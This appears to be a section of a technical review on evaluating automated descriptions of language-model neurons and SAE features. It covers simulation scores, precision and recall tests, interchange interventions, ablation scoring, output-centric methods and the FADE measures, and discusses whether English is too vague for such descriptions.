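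precision = words that fit and activate the neuron ÷ words that fit

recall = words that fit and activate the neuron ÷ words that activate it

where any activation above 0 counts. The average precision was 0.64, the average recall 0.50 and the average F1 0.56. Even among the best-scoring descriptions, then, the neuron ignored about a third of the words that the description covers, and the description left out half of the words that activated the neuron. The descriptions still contained real information, since descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00.

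Each listed word counts equally in these figures, however rare it is, and an activation barely above 0 counts as much as the strongest one, so the figures don't estimate accuracy on ordinary text. The recall test is demanding because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the strongest activations.

Within this group, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, which suggests that choosing the very highest scores would not lead to more accurate descriptions. A correlation near 0 is not surprising here, because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1 and such small differences are partly due to chance. The result therefore doesn't show that the simulation score is useless in general.

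### Where the descriptions went wrong

GPT-4 described one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron activated on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence about grocery shopping. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day. Huang and colleagues found that where the description wrongly predicted activation, the day had no "on" before it. They also found that the neuron activated consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". It therefore seems to respond partly to the phrase structure that "on Monday" and "on Facebook" share. The description "names after 'on'" would cover more of its behaviour, but not its activation on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening".

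Some neurons responded to both a concept and its opposite. GPT-4 described one neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron activated about as strongly when the researchers replaced "negligible impact" with "drastic impact". A description in terms of size or importance would probably have fitted better. Of the 100 descriptions with misses that the researchers inspected, at least six involved opposites. In most of the errors, the neuron activated on a coherent concept unrelated to the description, as expected if neurons are polysemantic.

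Descriptions of word form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other descriptions. This could be because spelling patterns are easier to state exactly, or because the neurons that respond to them are simpler.

If several neurons share a concept, a group of them might match a description better than one does. The researchers tested this by selecting neurons with similar descriptions and training a linear probe, a simple classifier that weights their activations to predict whether a word fits:

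| Neurons in the probe | F1, neurons with similar descriptions | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

F1 rose with group size, but the advantage over randomly chosen neurons shrank from 0.31 to 0.04. With 16 neurons, most of the accuracy therefore came from training the probe, and the descriptions added little.

### Swapping activations between prompts

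A neuron can respond to a concept without affecting what the model does with it. To test the second claim, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which copy a neuron's activation from one prompt into another:

1. GPT-2 XL processes the source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and the researchers record the neuron's activation.
2. GPT-2 XL processes the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
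3. If the neuron carries the year, the output should change from 2024 to 2001.

The interchange accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the output changes as expected. The researchers wrote two tasks for each of six concepts, which together account for about 27% of GPT-4's descriptions:

| Concept | Share of descriptions | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert 2 miles to kilometres |
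| Verbs | 9% | Continue "yesterday they also" with "played" |
| Locations | 4% | Name the capital of Canada |
| Names of people | 1% | Refer to Alice as "she" |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Name the day after Wednesday |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Refer to cats as "they" |

They checked that GPT-2 XL could do each task, so that a failure would not simply reflect the model's own mistakes. Each task had 256 prompt pairs.

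The researchers ranked neurons in three ways and swapped groups of them, from the top 1% of each ranking up to all of the neurons. The first ranking favored neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions matched the concept and had high scores, the second favored neurons whose activations correlated strongly with words for the concept, and the third was random. The correlation ranking did far better than the other two. The description ranking did about as well as the random one on most tasks and beat it only for numbers, where it still fell well short of the correlation ranking.

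The comparison was somewhat unfair to the descriptions because the correlation ranking used activations on the test inputs themselves. Also, so few descriptions mention time expressions or plurals that even a group of 1% of neurons would probably consist mostly of neurons with other descriptions. This scarcity could help explain why numbers, which the most descriptions mention, were the exception. It is a less convincing explanation for verbs, which 9% of the descriptions mention.

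### What the failed interventions show

Someone who used GPT-4's descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would have done little better than chance on most of these tasks. That is a serious problem for model editing, one of the main proposed uses of such descriptions.

The descriptions may still have been right about what activates the neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected, so even a perfectly described neuron would have failed. Their test requires the swapped neurons to carry enough information to determine the answer. In a layer of 6,400 neurons, swapping one leaves 6,399 that still reflect the year 2023. The test therefore can't distinguish a neuron that contributes a little to the answer from one that contributes nothing.

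Larger groups did have strong effects. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations had 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer, but that 20% is still 1,280 neurons. In middle and later layers, the researchers had to swap neurons in several consecutive layers to see an effect. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about another model, also reports a strong effect from a group. Steering 100 neurons selected by their activation differences and gradients shifted the model's output score by 11.06 and flipped its prediction, while steering random neurons shifted the score by 0.05.

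Intervening on a single neuron does sometimes work. In the Llama circuit for state capitals, Arora and colleagues changed one neuron's activation and switched the answer to most of 50 questions, and the neuron's description fitted its role. Descriptions also helped in MILAN's deletion experiment, where removing "text" neurons made a classifier less dependent on written labels. Descriptions can therefore help find neurons that matter for a task, but each case needs its own intervention to confirm it.

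The same description can also fit neurons with different roles. Huang and colleagues point out that "numerical values" could describe both an early neuron that detects a number and a later one that compares two numbers. Intervening on both in the same way could make one look irrelevant.

### Ablation scoring

OpenAI's own causal test, ablation scoring, replaces a neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which amounts to

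ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) ÷ D(mean)

D measures how much the replacement changes the model's predictions for the next token. It is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probability distributions with and without the replacement. D(simulated) is the value when the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(mean) is the value when the neuron's average activation replaces them everywhere.

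A score of 1 means that the simulated activations preserve the output perfectly, 0 means that they do no better than the average, and a negative score means that they do worse. For example, if D(mean) is 0.020 and D(simulated) is 0.015, the score is 0.25. If the neuron has almost no effect on the output, both D values are close to 0 and their ratio is unreliable.

Simulated activations are on a scale from 0 to 10, so they have to be converted to the neuron's own scale first:

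replacement = c × simulated activation + d

Oikarinen and Weng report that OpenAI set c and d using the correlation between simulated and true activations. For ablation scoring on vision neurons, Oikarinen and Weng instead searched for the values that best preserved the network's performance, which gave noticeably higher scores but took more compute. An ablation score therefore depends partly on how c and d are chosen.

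According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI mostly used the correlation score because ablation scoring took a lot of compute and the correlation was a reasonable proxy for it. Correlation needs only the stored activations and the simulator's predictions, while ablation scoring also requires running the subject model again for each neuron and text, once with the simulated activations and once with the average.

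Ablation scoring is causal, but it doesn't test whether a description covers the neuron's effect on the output. Suppose a neuron activates on full stops and makes a capital letter more likely in the next word. The description "full stops" could get a perfect ablation score without mentioning capital letters, because it predicts the right activations and the model's own weights turn those activations into the effect on the next word.

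### Describing what a neuron promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, approached this problem from the output side. They gave the explainer lists of tokens that a neuron or SAE feature makes more or less likely. They had two ways of finding these tokens:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the unit's output vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
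- **TokenChange** runs the model on 32 short texts, with and without setting the unit to a high activation. The explainer receives the tokens whose scores change most.

VocabProj reads the effect from the weights, while TokenChange measures it by intervening.

A feature's inputs and outputs can show different parts of what it does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper, gives the example of an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B. The feature activates most on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", which suggests events, and it promotes "week", "day" and "year", which suggests time. Together, these suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day".

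In a manual comparison of 100 features, descriptions from top examples and from VocabProj were similar for 41. For 23, they covered different aspects that could be combined, and for another 23, VocabProj described a more general concept. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests described below, so it may overstate how often the two kinds of description agree or complement each other.

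In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the unit more on average. The output test amplifies the unit while the model continues prompts such as "I think", then does the same with two random units. A judge has to pick the set of texts that matches the description. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

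The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. The neurons are from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the SAE features are from the vectors between the layers of Gemma 2 2B.

| Source of the description | Neurons, input | Neurons, output | Features, input | Features, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 85.6 | 36.9 | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| Transluce's best-of-25 descriptions | 89.8 | 39.0 | – | – |
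| VocabProj | 71.2 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| One description from all three kinds of data | 86.2 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Three separate descriptions joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 | 57.7 | 66.9 |

On the output test, descriptions of neurons based on top examples did barely better than guessing. If we assume that the judge either recognises the right texts or guesses, it recognised them for about 5% of neurons using these descriptions, and for 19% using descriptions from VocabProj, which are based on the neuron's output. Even the output-based descriptions therefore failed to identify most neurons' effects.

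Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that combining the methods works best. This is clearly true for the Gemma features, where the combined descriptions did best on both tests. For neurons, combining was more of a compromise, since Transluce's descriptions did best on the input test and no combination beat VocabProj on the output test.

Each test favours descriptions written from the same kind of information that the test uses. VocabProj lists tokens that the neuron promotes, and steering makes the model produce more of them. The output test also amplifies each unit until the model's predictions change by a fixed amount, which may require activations far above normal. A description could pass this test without capturing the neuron's effect on ordinary text.

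The input test is also lenient, because a slightly higher average is enough to pass. A description that is far too broad can easily pass, such as "the word 'stop'" for the neuron that responds only to a negated "stop".

VocabProj needs no probe dataset. By the paper's estimate, describing all the feed-forward units in Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times less compute with VocabProj than with top examples from 25,000 texts. The compute estimate for TokenChange is even lower, but it seems to omit the separate run that each unit needs. At 1,024 tokens per unit, TokenChange would process more text than the top-example method after about 3,100 units. VocabProj and TokenChange both describe effects through the model's vocabulary, so they may fail for neurons whose effects are hard to express as a list of words.

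### Four measures in FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combined tests of both claims. FADE has four measures:

- **Clarity** tests whether texts written from the description activate the unit more than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness** tests whether natural texts that express the concept have higher activations than those that do not.
- **Purity** tests whether the unit's highest activations are limited to texts that express the concept.
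- **Faithfulness** tests whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

The measures can disagree in informative ways. For example, one feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". The description scored low on clarity because most sentences about belts don't activate the feature, but high on responsiveness and purity because the rated texts that mentioned belts happened to contain the expression.

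For a sample of 1,000 Llama neurons, many of Transluce's descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that high simulation scores can hide false alarms and misses. But a description can be correct and still have low purity if the neuron also responds to other things.

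Faithfulness is calculated from the share of the model's continuations that express the concept:

faithfulness = (highest share − share with the unit set to 0) ÷ (1 − share with the unit set to 0)

If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the unit set to 0 and in at most 28% at other settings, faithfulness is (0.28 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or 0.20. Average faithfulness was 0.01 to 0.03 for neurons in each of four layers of Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.17 for SAE features.

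The comparison is unfair to neurons. Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's existing activation, which changes little if it is near 0, but used multiples of the highest activation in the dataset for the features. Neurons also score no higher on this measure for suppressing a concept. So although a result near 0 fits the failed single-neuron swaps in GPT-2 XL, it doesn't show that the neurons have no effect on the concept.

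Feldhus and Kopf note that most automated measures are still correlational. Combining them with causal tests matters because the two kinds of measure can conflict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and one based on interventions. The description that best predicts a unit's activations could therefore describe the unit's effect less accurately than another description would.

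### Is English too vague?

Huang and colleagues also question whether ordinary language is suitable for describing neurons. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could refer to pizza ingredients, other Italian food or both. Other descriptions name a category and then one part of it. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on question marks. Readers of a stored description usually can't ask what was meant, as they could in conversation.

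A restricted form of English could avoid such ambiguities, but readers would have to learn its rules. Huang and colleagues argue that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may then be better. Atkinson and Feucht agree that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague, and that it is unclear what form descriptions should take.

Vagueness can't explain most of the errors in the precision and recall tests, though it is a real problem. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences, and the average F1 was still only 0.56. The description "days of the week" is clear, but it was wrong about the neuron, and a program that checked for the seven names would have made the same mistakes.

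Some of the vagueness probably comes from OpenAI's prompt, whose worked examples also use "related to". An English description can be narrower, such as "'stop' after a negation", if the explainer has evidence for it. That evidence could come from texts that nearly fit the description but don't activate the neuron. *Automating interpretability with agents 2*, a forum post about SAE features, describes an agent that looks for such texts and tests the feature's effect on the output before it chooses a description.

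Formal languages also have limits. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" for a vision neuron was precise but left out the vertical rails that all three have. A program can easily test whether a word ends in "ing", but to recognise sarcasm or a broken promise it would probably need to call a language model, which would make the description vague again.

The best format for a description may depend on the neuron, since code suits spelling and fixed phrases, while English suits concepts that are hard to define by rules. Descriptions in either format would be clearer with a few examples that narrowly fit or narrowly miss them. For "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", the neuron's activation on a single question mark would show whether it responds only to periods.
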